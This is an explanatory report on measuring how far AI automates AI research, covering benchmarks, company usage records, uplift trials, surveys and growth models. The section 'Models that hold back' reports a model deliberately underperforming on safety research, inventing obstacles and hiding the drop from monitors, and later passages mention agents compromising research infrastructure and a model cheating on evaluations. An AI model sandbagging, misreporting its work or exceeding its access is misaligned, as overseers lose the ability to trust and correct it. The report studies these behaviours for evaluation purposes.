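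METR's and Epoch AI's results are good evidence that AI does better on verifiable tasks than on judgement tasks. It is harder to tell whether the gap is growing, because the two kinds of task have no common scale. Suppose a model's success rate rises from 40% to 80% on verifiable tasks and from 10% to 30% on judgement tasks. The difference has grown from 30 percentage points to 50, but the ratio has shrunk from 4 to about 2.7. For forecasting, a better measure would be the time between AI matching experts at the verifiable parts of a job and matching them at the judgement parts. If that time is getting shorter, the gap is closing in the sense that matters for full automation.

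There are reasons to expect the gap in judgement to close. Models' evaluation designs improved from clearly below METR's bar to borderline above it in about a year. Companies can also turn some judgement into verifiable tasks. A laboratory with records of thousands of finished experiments could show a model two old proposals, have it predict which one worked better, and reward correct predictions. This would directly train the model to choose experiments, the skill that made the difference in the invented laboratory B. It might not help much with unusual ideas, because the records would cover only ideas that people thought worth trying.

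Another approach is to have AI grade open-ended work and train models on the grades. In Hong's results, however, the models preferred their own output to better human work. Training on such grades could make the models more confident in their existing style without improving their judgement. Human grades avoid that bias, but experts are slow and expensive.

A narrower gap between verifiable tasks and judgement tasks would not always mean faster automation. If gains from reinforcement learning shrink, progress on verifiable tasks could slow to the pace of progress on judgement tasks. An evaluator should therefore report performance on both kinds of task, not only the difference.

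### Models that hold back

All these tests assume that the model is trying to do well. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an exception. OpenAI staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during some safety research. OpenAI then gave the model matched coding tasks with different stated purposes. The model completed about 16% of the graded items when told the work was capabilities research, but only about 10% when told it was safety research.

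The model did not admit that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the drop in quality. The drop was associated with ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitoring. OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

This makes the model look less capable than it is, the opposite of what cheating did to GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. An evaluator who saw only the 10% figure would underestimate the model's ability by more than a third. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, showed essentially no gap between the two framings, so a comparison that used only safety-framed tasks would also understate the progress since then.

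Ordinary tests of AI R&D are closer to the capabilities framing, so the finding doesn't show that their scores are too low. It is more relevant to tasks like METR's evaluation design task, because designing evaluations is a form of safety research. Nobody has shown that models deliberately underperformed on that task, and poor judgement is a simpler explanation for weak designs. An evaluator could test for deliberate underperformance by giving the same model equivalent design tasks with a neutral purpose and having staff grade both sets without knowing which was which.

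## Records of AI use inside AI companies

Unlike tests, company records show how much real work people hand to AI, including work that no benchmark covers. But most of these records measure activity, such as code written or agents started, which can increase greatly without the company producing better models any sooner.

### Code

The most quoted record is the share of a company's merged code, meaning code accepted into its shared codebase, that AI wrote. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude writes over 80% of the code the company merges. In The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* (2026), Greg Brockman gives a similar figure and adds that it is hard to know how much AI is not writing. If an engineer describes a function in detail, an agent drafts it and the engineer rewrites a third of it, nobody can say exactly what share AI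 wrote.

The share of code written by AI also becomes harder to interpret as it nears 100%. It would rise from 80% to 99% if AI took over 19 of every 20 lines that people still write. It would also reach 99% if people wrote the same amount of code and AI wrote 25 times as much as it did before, perhaps mostly unnecessary tests.

Code merged per person has no such ceiling. At OpenAI, code per researcher reached about 7.45 times its earlier average. This figure is not directly comparable with the eightfold rise at Anthropic, because the two have different baselines and cover different people. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

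Anthropic's two figures don't show whether its engineers have stopped writing code themselves. Suppose both cover the same code, and people wrote all of it in 2024. If the volume has since grown eightfold and Claude now writes 80% of it, people write 1.6 times as much as they did in 2024. If Claude writes 90%, they write 0.8 times as much. Anthropic's figure of "over 80%" is therefore consistent with people writing either more or less code than in 2024.

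Counting lines of code can overstate useful output, because an agent may write 200 lines where a careful engineer would write 50. Managers who set targets for code volume give staff a reason to accept all 200. Epoch AI tried to measure work instead of lines by studying 41 core contributors to the public code for OpenAI's Codex. AI judges estimated how long each merged change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the estimates added up to more than 24 hours on 8% of contributors' days, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or something different.

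In 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang compared activity with output more directly and found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. At the top of that range, each release involved more than twice as much coding as before. Releases may have become larger or better, in which case their number understates the gain. Even so, a count of code changes would have greatly overstated the increase in what reached users.

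Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking more than code, including how much AI R&D the AI performs itself, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its compute. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported the first of these measures in September. A company where AI writes over 80% of the code but leads about a quarter of the research still depends heavily on people. However, the 26% figure would change with the definition of leading and with how much weight a ten-minute job gets relative to a month-long one. It could rise just because staff gave AI many more small jobs.

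### Agents and what they cost

OpenAI's figures show that its researchers' use of coding agents grew quickly in 2026. At the start of the year, the median researcher, ranked by agent use, used them only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. These amounts are based on the API prices outside customers pay, not on what the agents cost OpenAI to run.

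Use is very uneven. Everyone in the top tenth uses at least $7,000 worth of AI a day, and nobody in the bottom half uses more than about $600, so the top tenth uses at least twice as much as the whole bottom half. Total use could therefore double because a few enthusiasts started more agents, even if most people worked as before. Fortune (2026) attributes the gap to the fact that a few people are comfortable running many agents, while most use them more hesitantly.

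Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported in November that top researchers' AI use was costing as much as $23,000 a day. That is more than three times the September figure for the 90th percentile, but the two numbers may describe different groups. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, measures growth better by fitting separate trends to different periods. Monthly doubling can't last long, because after a year a researcher who began at $600 a day would be using about $2.5 million a day.

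These sums can be compared with researchers' pay, and OpenAI added a comparison with human labour costs in November. If a researcher costs a hypothetical $2,000 per working day in salary and benefits, agents would cost 30% of that for the median researcher and three and a half times that for one at the 90th percentile. This ratio is a poor measure of who does more of the work, because a bill can include many failed attempts. It also falls if agents get cheaper, even when they do just as much.

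One advantage of measuring spending rather than counting agents is that high spending suggests managers think the agents are worth it. A company short of chips gives up something else when its staff run agents, such as sales to customers or more experiments. This inference fails if researchers have no budget limit, or if the company rewards heavy use for its own sake.

OpenAI also measures how long agents run. Before June, their total running time was less than the research staff's total working time. By mid-August, agents ran for about 25 hours (3.1 eight-hour days) for every day of human work, the equivalent of roughly one agent running day and night per researcher, on average.

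An hour of an agent's time is not equivalent to an hour of a person's. Agents are usually faster when they succeed, but they may spend hours on an approach that fails. A slower model would increase the number of agent hours, since it would take longer to do the same work.

The number of researchers who run four or more agents at once is also rising. OpenAI counts each person's daily peak, including subagents, which an agent starts by itself. A researcher could therefore be counted after giving one agent a single request that it splits among several subagents. If subagents become cheap enough to use for trivial jobs, the number will keep rising even if people don't delegate more research.

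### Experiments

The number of experiments run is a closer measure of research progress than the amount of code written. In August 2026, OpenAI's number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI notes that the increase coincided with wider use of Codex, but that its compute also grew significantly. More compute would allow more experiments even if nobody used an agent.

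The average also depends on who is counted. Fortune described the record as experiments per researcher, but OpenAI leaves out people who run none. Suppose two specialists run 30 experiments each and eight colleagues run five each, for an average of ten. If the eight colleagues stop running experiments, the average triples to 30, although the total falls from 100 to 60.

The number of experiments can also rise while the experiments themselves become smaller or worse. For example, an agent might launch 50 variations of an idea overnight, and the researcher might abandon 45 of them without learning anything. Conversely, choosing better experiments can double progress while the count stays the same, as in the hypothetical laboratory B. A more useful record would give each experiment's compute and purpose, whether it finished, and whether its result changed what the researchers did next.

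OpenAI's record is harder to interpret for August, an unusual month for its research. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down a service used for training and then restored it with tighter restrictions. From then until August 6, most of the compute for reinforcement learning experiments on its Astra models went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements. New restrictions on Astra followed on August 7. In the next week, Astra's allocation of chips for these experiments fell by a further 59.2%, but researchers offset about 85% of the drop by moving work to other models.

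Researchers can evidently stay busy when they can't run the experiments they most want, so a count of experiments or of chips in use might barely change. Records of how a company divides its compute are more informative because they show which models and kinds of work gained or lost compute.

### Researchers' time and the capital share

If AI takes over part of a researcher's job, she should spend less time on that part. Chan and colleagues propose software that would sort researchers' screen activity into categories such as coding, designing experiments, directing AI and reviewing its output. A shift from doing the research to directing and reviewing AI would be strong evidence of automation, but weaker evidence of faster research, because someone who saves 15 hours of coding and spends 15 more checking code has saved no time overall. The software would also miss any thinking researchers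 do away from their screens.

OpenAI has published a small piece of evidence of this kind. Several of its teams held office hours to help researchers fix faulty experiments, but attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped its sessions to spend the time on other improvements. Posts in one of the main channels for technical help also declined, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions did not move to another channel run by people. This is more convincing than a count of agents because researchers still have problems to solve but ask colleagues for help less often.

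The capital share measures automation through a company's accounts:

capital share = research compute costs / total research spending × 100%

The capital share of a laboratory's total spending should rise as AI takes over work from paid staff, but it also rises for other reasons. A laboratory that spends $600 million on research compute and $400 million on everything else has a capital share of 60%. If it adds a training run costing $600 million, the share rises to 75%, even though AI does no more of the research. If it instead spends an extra $100 million on AI agents, the share rises only to about 64%.

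Chan and colleagues therefore suggest considering the capital share together with how compute is distributed. An increase in compute for internal agents, especially relative to compute for customers, would be a better sign of automation than an increase in total compute. More efficient agents could hide this change by doing more work with fewer chips.

### Two proposals for tracking automation

In a March 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics in four groups. They cover automation, the pace of AI progress and what they call the oversight gap, the difference between how much checking AI R&D needs and how much it gets.

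| Group | What it would record | What it is meant to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | Results on research tests, including against people and mixed teams; misaligned behaviour; whether safeguards catch deliberate sabotage; compute saved at fixed performance | What AI could automate, how fast it is improving, and whether a company could catch a misbehaving system |
| Survey | Staff estimates of AI's benefits; AI's part in high-stakes decisions | How useful AI is to different teams, and how far people rely on it for important choices |
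| Operational | Researchers' time; defects in AI's work; attempts by AI to subvert research | What people still do, and whether their checking is adequate |
| Organisational | Headcount and differences in researchers' performance; uses of compute; capital share; actions AI may take without approval | Whether resources and authority are moving from people to AI |

AI companies would collect most of this data, since only they have the records. Chan and colleagues consider headcount, compute use and capital share relatively straightforward to track, but think tracing defects in AI's work is much more demanding. Outside organisations could estimate headcount and compute from public sources, and could design surveys and time-tracking software. Governments could set up confidential reporting and perhaps receive industry-wide totals.

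The metrics are most useful together. If AI's part in important decisions grew while defects in its work became more common, the company would have more reason to worry than if either happened alone. Comparing the metrics for safety teams with those for other teams could also show whether AI was speeding up capabilities development more than safety work.

Toner and colleagues had published their own list in January for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. It has less on misbehaviour and failures of oversight, but more on AI's contribution to the research itself. Its suggestions include recording the fraction of improvements for which AI would deserve first authorship, and comparing how much compute goes to experiments designed by AI and to those designed by people. The comparison would show how far a company's leaders trust AI's research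 judgement.

They also suggest tracking the gap between the models a company uses internally and those it has released, a metric missing from Chan and colleagues' list. A company that keeps its best model to itself for longer may be getting more research value from it.

Toner and colleagues marked the indicators they thought especially valuable or especially easy to collect. They marked the size and sophistication of the tasks people delegate to AI as especially valuable, but gave neither mark to spending and employment patterns. Chan and colleagues are more optimistic about company accounts, and call it straightforward to separate compute costs from labour costs. A finance department could probably do this, but a single training run can move the capital share so much that records of what people delegate deserve more weight than the accounts.

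Both proposals depend on honest reporting, but companies have reasons to overstate or understate how much they automate. Toner and colleagues note that a company might share selectively to attract investment, which would favour impressive figures. Chan and colleagues worry that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention. Outside checks would help with both problems. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access to its internal data, partly so that they can monitor its metrics. Common definitions would matter just as much, since two honest companies could report very different shares of AI-written code if they measured it differently.

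### Replacement or extra activity

AI replaces research labour when people spend fewer hours to get the same finished research. OpenAI says much of its research aims to integrate an improvement into one of its core models, so adopted improvements are a reasonable unit of output. If a laboratory's staff produced 20 such improvements in a quarter and later produced 50 of similar value, working 10,000 hours each time, the average labour per improvement would fall from 500 hours to 200.

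The fall from 500 hours to 200 would be good evidence of replacement only if compute per improvement had not risen, because extra chips might otherwise explain the fall. A company would also have to judge improvements by their measured benefit, because staff could raise a simple count by splitting each improvement into several.

| Record | AI mainly adds activity | AI replaces research labour |
|---|---|---|
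| Human hours per adopted improvement | Little change | Falls without more compute per improvement |
| Researchers' time | Moves from doing the work to checking AI's work | Falls for a whole activity, including the checking |
| Experiments | More runs, many of them abandoned | More useful results from similar compute |
| Delegated work | More small jobs | More choosing and interpreting of experiments |

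The public records from 2026 fit the middle column better, with exceptions. Code and agent use have grown enormously, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of what OpenAI's agents produced through August. Technical support is the clearest case of AI replacing people's work. OpenAI's November report lists code changed and experiments as outputs, along with a capability index, but code and experiments are still steps toward a better model.

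Headcount would be a poor tiebreaker, because a company might hire more researchers even as AI took over much of their old work. Chan and colleagues expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, since each person can accomplish more with AI's help. Layoffs could come very late, or happen because the company was short of money.

If AI did nearly everything except set the research direction, the few people who did that might still limit the pace of progress. Chan and colleagues warn that automating this last activity could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the metrics. If setting direction took up 2% of researchers' time, automating it would raise the company-wide average share of work that is automated by only two percentage points. Companies should therefore report separately on the activities that still slow research down, however few hours people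 spend on them.

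## How much AI speeds up individual researchers

Researcher uplift compares how much researchers achieve with AI to how much the same people would achieve without it. An uplift of three means that a researcher gets as much done with AI as she would by thinking, reading, typing and holding meetings three times as fast without it. Company records aren't enough to measure uplift because they show only what researchers do with AI.

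### Faster tasks, faster people and more people

Suppose a researcher spends half of an eight-hour day coding and the other half on everything else, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. If AI makes the coding instantaneous, she finishes the day's work in four hours. She has become infinitely faster at coding but only twice as fast overall. For a fixed mix of work, the formula is:

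overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − s + s/g)

Here s is the share of the researcher's time that the affected tasks took before AI, and g is how many times faster AI makes them. If AI instantly did the tasks that had taken 90% of her time, she would be ten times as fast.

The estimated speed-up can depend heavily on whether the share of time spent on each task is measured before or after AI arrived, a question Cunningham (2026) examines in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*. For example, someone might now spend four hours a day coding with AI, four times as fast as before, and four hours in meetings. The same work would have taken 20 hours without AI, which suggests a speed-up of 2.5. But if they also spent four hours a day coding before AI, the work they did in a day then would now take five hours, a speed-up of only 1.6.

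The two answers differ because people do more of the tasks that AI speeds up. METR (2026) therefore separates the gain on old tasks, the gain on new tasks and the gain in value. In one of its examples, an engineer splits an eight-hour day equally between documents, which take an hour each, and code changes, which take five hours each. AI then cuts the time for a code change to one hour. The engineer still splits the day equally and still produces four documents, but now completes four code changes instead of 0.8. To get the value of a day's work, METR multiplies the number of documents by the number of code changes and takes the square root.

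| Question | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster is the old day's work? | 8 hours ÷ 4.8 hours | 1.67 |
| How much more valuable is a day's output? | √(4 × 4) ÷ √(4 × 0.8) | 2.24 |
| How much longer would the new day's work take without AI? | 24 hours ÷ 8 hours | 3.00 |

The gains come in this order whenever people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time sensibly. Researcher uplift is closest to the gain in value. In the instant-coding example, the doubling is a gain on old tasks, so the researcher's uplift would be more than two if she could make good use of extra code.

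The last two rows can differ greatly. If AI takes an hour to build a dashboard that would have taken someone a month by hand, the time saving is nearly a month, but the dashboard may be worth only an hour of their time. METR calls such work a "Cadillac task".

Making every employee four times as fast is worth much more than having four times as many employees, as Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares an uplift of ten to a time warp in which a researcher lives through ten days for each day outside. Ten ordinary researchers would achieve less, because they have to coordinate and some steps can't start until others finish.

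### METR's trials

A controlled trial measures uplift by making people do some of their work without AI. METR ran the best-known one from February to June 2025. It recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, had them list tasks from their own projects, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%; METR, 2026). Afterwards, the developers estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%.

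The slowdown is weak evidence about today's models, and people disputed what it meant even at the time. The programmer Simon Willison suspected that AI tools had a learning curve steep enough that developers would need more practice to benefit. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that he had kept tasks out of the trial when they seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. He also left out large open-ended tasks, where he thought AI might have helped more. The trial's more lasting finding is that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

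METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Across more than 800 tasks, AI reduced the time taken by 18% for the original developers and 4% for the new ones, but both confidence intervals ran from a substantial speed-up to a 9% slowdown. In February 2026 METR said the data were unreliable evidence of AI's current effect.

The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the study, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of surveyed participants said they withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

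Leaving tasks like that out of a trial can hide nearly all of the speed-up. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks that AI doesn't speed up, and one 20-hour task that AI cuts to two hours. The eleven tasks would take 40 hours without AI and 22 hours with it, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. If the developer leaves out the long task, the trial will show no speed-up.

Developers also found it hard to say how long a task took when they worked on something else while an agent ran. Some abandoned tasks when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than in its raw results, but it can't tell from its data how much larger.

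### Comparing two models

Studies can avoid the refusals by letting everyone use AI. In a pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast.

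In this design, METR chooses the task, so participants can't withhold tasks that suit AI or drift toward easier work. The design also measures the time people need to reach equal performance, which is close to the definition of uplift.

But 1.8 is the ratio between two models' uplifts, and the pilot didn't measure either one against working without AI. METR could compare Opus 4.6 with an older model, then that model with one older still, and multiply the ratios back to a time when AI hardly helped. Errors would multiply too, so if four ratios were each 20% too high, the total would be about twice the true value. The task is also verifiable, which suits AI, so a newer model may help less with research as a whole.

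### What transcripts can add

Analyzing transcripts of people's conversations with coding agents is cheaper than running a trial. In an exploratory analysis, METR (2026) used 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. An AI judge estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work in each transcript. METR divided this estimate by the time the staff member spent and found time savings of a factor of about 1.5 to 13.

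These numbers measure the gain only on new tasks for which people chose to use a coding agent. In eight code changes checked for one staff member, work they would not have done without AI accounted for about 47% of the estimated time. The judge also tended to estimate longer times than people did. METR's researcher therefore treated the results as a soft upper limit on uplift.

The person with the largest saving ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Trials that assign one task at a time could miss the benefit of running agents in parallel. However, the extra tasks completed this way may be the least valuable ones, and data from one heavy user isn't enough to tell.

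### What workers report

From February to April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked three questions directly about value, including how long people would have needed without AI to deliver equally valuable work. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. When METR asked about speed instead, the median was 3 times, which fits the expected gap between time saved and value.

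On one of the value questions, the median respondent reported a gain of 2 for March 2026, remembered a gain of 1.3 for March 2025 and expected 2.5 for March 2027. METR notes that the remembered figure is close to what developers in its first trial believed at about that time, when AI was slowing them down. The survey covered different people, so their memories could be right, but the similarity to an earlier mistaken belief is some reason to doubt them.

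The sample is also unlikely to be typical, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the trial. Seven respondents gave at least two value estimates of ten or more. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

Anthropic's staff have reported larger gains with each generation of models:

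| Period | Who reported | Typical gain reported |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Fewer than 20 people, on Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 |
| Spring 2026 | About 130 people in a Slack poll, on Claude Mythos Preview | 4 |
| November 2026 | Staff speaking informally about internal models | 12 |

The models have improved, but these figures aren't directly comparable because Anthropic asked different groups of people and the last figure didn't come from a formal survey. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think about how long their current tasks would take without AI. Their answers would then measure gains on new tasks, which can grow much faster than uplift.

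In April, Redwood Research similarly complained that Anthropic had published almost nothing about the survey behind the fourfold figure and had not explained what it meant by productivity. Redwood Research guessed, with low confidence, that the uplift was about 1.55x, and thought that well-informed Anthropic employees would give a number closer to 1.5x than to 4x.

The informal figure of 12 would be extraordinary if it referred to uplift. If researchers kept the same mix of tasks, AI would have to do at least 92% of their old work instantly. It could do somewhat less if the extra output on accelerated tasks was very valuable, but it would still have to speed up much besides coding. Cotra thinks an uplift of about ten is plausible and notes that the staff reports roughly agree. But she inferred her figure from Anthropic's overall rate of progress, which requires disputed assumptions about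 how labour and compute combine.

### METR's criticisms of Anthropic's survey

The way a company runs a survey can also push answers downward. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) examined a survey of 16 Anthropic employees about Claude Opus 4.6. The survey was Anthropic's main evidence that the model could not automate AI R&D. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

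The lowest-probability answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 49% and one who thought it was zero would both have chosen it. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

The survey's introduction told employees that their answers would help Anthropic decide whether to rule out a higher risk level. A heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording could encourage people to understate what the model could do.

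Anthropic contacted the five employees whose initial answers implied more risk to clarify what they meant, but did not follow up with people whose answers implied less risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but selective follow-up like this can only shift the total toward less risk. One of the five never directly answered the question after being contacted, and METR objected to Anthropic still counting this person as a no.

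METR agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, but based this on other evidence, such as its own tests and months of public use. It asked for larger samples, neutral wording and details of how long respondents had used the model. In a separate survey report, METR recommends measuring uplift by asking managers or people who study productivity, because they may judge the value of employees' work better than the employees do.

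### Working backwards from code

In July 2026, Kwa inferred uplift from Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code per person. He assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before, that researchers had spent half their time coding, and that AI helped only with coding. He also assumed that researchers divide their time to produce the most research.

In his simplest model, coding and other work contribute to research like this:

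research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time spent on coding before AI. If the amount of code rises by a factor of M and other work stays the same, the uplift is M^β. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

The formula assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. Kwa tested other assumptions by varying the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily code and other work can replace each other. At zero, researchers need the two in fixed proportions, and at high values they can do well with mostly code.

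| Elasticity | Coding speed-up needed | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Impossible | None | None |
| 0.3 | About 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

If coding and other work substitute poorly, researchers have little use for more code. They would produce eight times as much code only if coding had become extremely fast, which would free most of their coding time for other work. If the two substitute well, researchers would spend more of the day coding, so a much smaller speed-up per hour could produce the same increase in code. The uplift is close to 2.8 in both cases, partly because an eightfold increase happens to be near the point where the two effects cancel.

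Suppose research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, and coding takes up half of the work. If AI made coding instantaneous, researchers could at most double their other work, so they could use at most twice as much code. An eightfold rise in code would then mean that most of it was wasted. Kwa concludes that code and other work must be at least moderately substitutable, but this depends on researchers using their time sensibly. A sceptic could conclude from the same numbers that researchers are writing code they don't need.

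Kwa also considered whether AI helps most with low-stakes code. In one version, low-stakes code took half of coding time before AI. To match the eightfold rise, AI would have to make that code about 23 times as fast to write, and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast. The uplift would then be about 2.5, and it ranged from 2.33 to 2.66 across the mixes he found plausible.

These figures are too high if AI makes code wordier. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per completed task when they could use AI. Taking 1.83 as a rough middle value, Kwa reduced the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold, which gave an uplift between 1.84 and 2.08. He doubts that verbosity explains much more of the rise, because code per person more than tripled between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, even though AI already wrote most of it at the start of that period.

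His colleague Nate Rush gives more weight to the objections. If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold. Kwa's simplest formula would then give an uplift of about 1.6, almost the same as Redwood Research's guess.

The share of time that researchers once spent coding matters even more. Kwa's figure of 50% is roughly the median of what people told him was reasonable. The simplest formula gives 1.9 at 30% and 4.3 at 70%. Anthropic could narrow this range with old calendars or time-use surveys.

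An average can also hide large differences between people. Suppose half the staff write 15 times as much code and the other half write the same amount as before. The average rise is still eightfold, but the formula gives uplifts of 3.9 and 1, which average 2.4 rather than Kwa's 2.83. Help with work other than coding would raise the estimate. If AI also made that work 1.3 times as fast, Kwa's 2.83 would become 3.22. After weighing the objections, he puts his central estimate at about 2.5.

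### The figure to trust, and how to get a better one

The best-supported estimate of uplift for researchers at Anthropic in the first half of 2026 is about two, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 3. Kwa's calculation deserves more weight than the staff's estimate of four because Kwa starts from recorded output and states the assumptions. METR's survey of value gives a similar number, though for a much broader group of workers.

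Uplift has probably risen since then, but nobody has published good evidence of how much. The most carefully measured result is METR's comparison of Opus 4.6 with Fable 5, which found a 1.8-fold gain on one well-suited task. Going from an uplift of 2 to 12 would take about three successive gains of that size, each applying to research as a whole. Anthropic's internal models are stronger than Fable 5, so an uplift well above 2 is plausible, but a figure of 12 should carry little weight without a clear definition and supporting data.

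A convincing measurement would extend METR's pilot to real projects inside an AI company. The company would draw projects at random from its planned research, including some that require people to choose experiments as well as code them. It would randomly assign researchers to use either the newest model or one old enough to give little help, and would give both groups equal compute. Researchers could run as many agents as they liked, and would need several weeks per project so that bad early choices had time to slow the work. Experts who didn't know which model each researcher had used would then judge how long each group took to reach results of equal value.

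Few companies would want to slow down many of their researchers for weeks, so the trial might have to be small. Even a small trial could help a company correct its regular staff surveys if participants also estimated their own uplift, because the company could compare those estimates with the measured uplift. METR knows of only one study that collected both measured and self-reported gains from the same developers, its own 2025 trial. The company would have to repeat its own trial as models changed, because nobody knows whether people overestimate by the same amount when AI helps them a little and when it helps them a lot.

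## How faster researchers translate into faster AI progress

A researcher uplift of two does not double the pace of AI progress, because progress also depends on compute for training and experiments. Forecasters relate these quantities with a small set of equations. Much of their disagreement about how much a given uplift speeds up progress comes from using different values for a few parameters in those equations.

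### Training compute times software

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from software:

effective compute = A × T

Here T is training compute and A is software efficiency. If A doubles, a model needs half as much training compute to reach the same ability. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. By 2026, better methods had cut the training time needed to match its loss by a factor of 700, or about 2.5 per year.

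Because A and T multiply, their growth rates add:

g = g_A + g_T

In this equation, g is the number of times effective compute doubles in a year, and g_A and g_T are the corresponding numbers for software efficiency and training compute.

Suppose software efficiency and training compute each quadruple every year. Each contributes two doublings, so effective compute doubles four times a year, a 16-fold increase. Doubling that pace would take eight doublings a year. If training compute still contributes two, software must contribute six, which means software progress has to be three times as fast.

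In November 2026, Cotra applied this reasoning to METR's finding that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. She estimated that software progress would have to be 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She then widened the range to between 2 and 3 because both the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain.

### Labour and experiments

Software progress depends on research effort, which combines labour with experiment compute. The simplest formula, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, is:

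R = L^α × E^(1−α)

Research effort (R) depends on research labour from people and AI (L) and on experiment compute (E). The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour matters. If labour and experiment compute both double, effort doubles whatever the value of α.

Cotra assumes that labour (L) and experiment compute matter about equally, so α, the exponent on labour, is 0.5. If experiment compute grows no faster than usual, tripling research effort requires tripling the square root of L, which takes nine times the labour. Her range of 2 to 3 for software progress therefore corresponds to 4 to 9 for labour.

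More experiment compute would lower these figures. If it were also three times its usual level, three times the labour would be enough. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to add experiment compute as its researchers became faster, because each input limits how useful the other can be.

The labour needed to double overall progress also depends on software's share of progress before the acceleration. If that share is w, the formula is:

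labour needed = (1 + 1/w)^(1/α)

| Software's share of earlier progress (w) | Weight of labour (α) | Software speed-up needed | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 3 times | 9 times |
| 2/3 | 0.7 | 2.5 times | 3.7 times |
| 2/3 | 0.55 | 2.5 times | 5.3 times |
| 2/3 | 0.3 | 2.5 times | 21 times |
| 1/2 | 0.3 | 3 times | 39 times |

The row with 5.3 times the labour uses the assumptions Redwood Research preferred in April, though it also found weights of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. Redwood Research said the AI Futures Project's model would require about eight times the labour. Anthropic had said that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40 times if that uplift was the fourfold gain its staff had reported. Redwood Research was very sceptical of that figure. The last row shows that a figure that high is possible only if labour matters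 much less than experiment compute.

Software's share is the easier of the two assumptions to check. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that software efficiency grows three- to tenfold a year and that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year. These rates would put software's share at roughly 40% to 60%. The weight of labour is much less certain and changes the answer more.

The same equations can predict overall progress from uplift. An uplift of about two seems likely for early 2026. With Cotra's equal weights, that would make software progress 1.4 times as fast but overall progress only 1.2 times as fast. With Redwood Research's assumptions, overall progress would be 1.3 times as fast.

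### When discoveries get harder

So far the calculation assumes that a given amount of effort always buys the same rate of progress. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Adding this effect gives:

g_A = k × R / A^β

The constant k only sets the units, and β measures how quickly discoveries get harder. If β is 1, each doubling of software efficiency takes twice as much effort as the last. Software efficiency can then keep growing at a steady rate only if research effort grows just as fast. AI companies have roughly done this by hiring people and buying chips.

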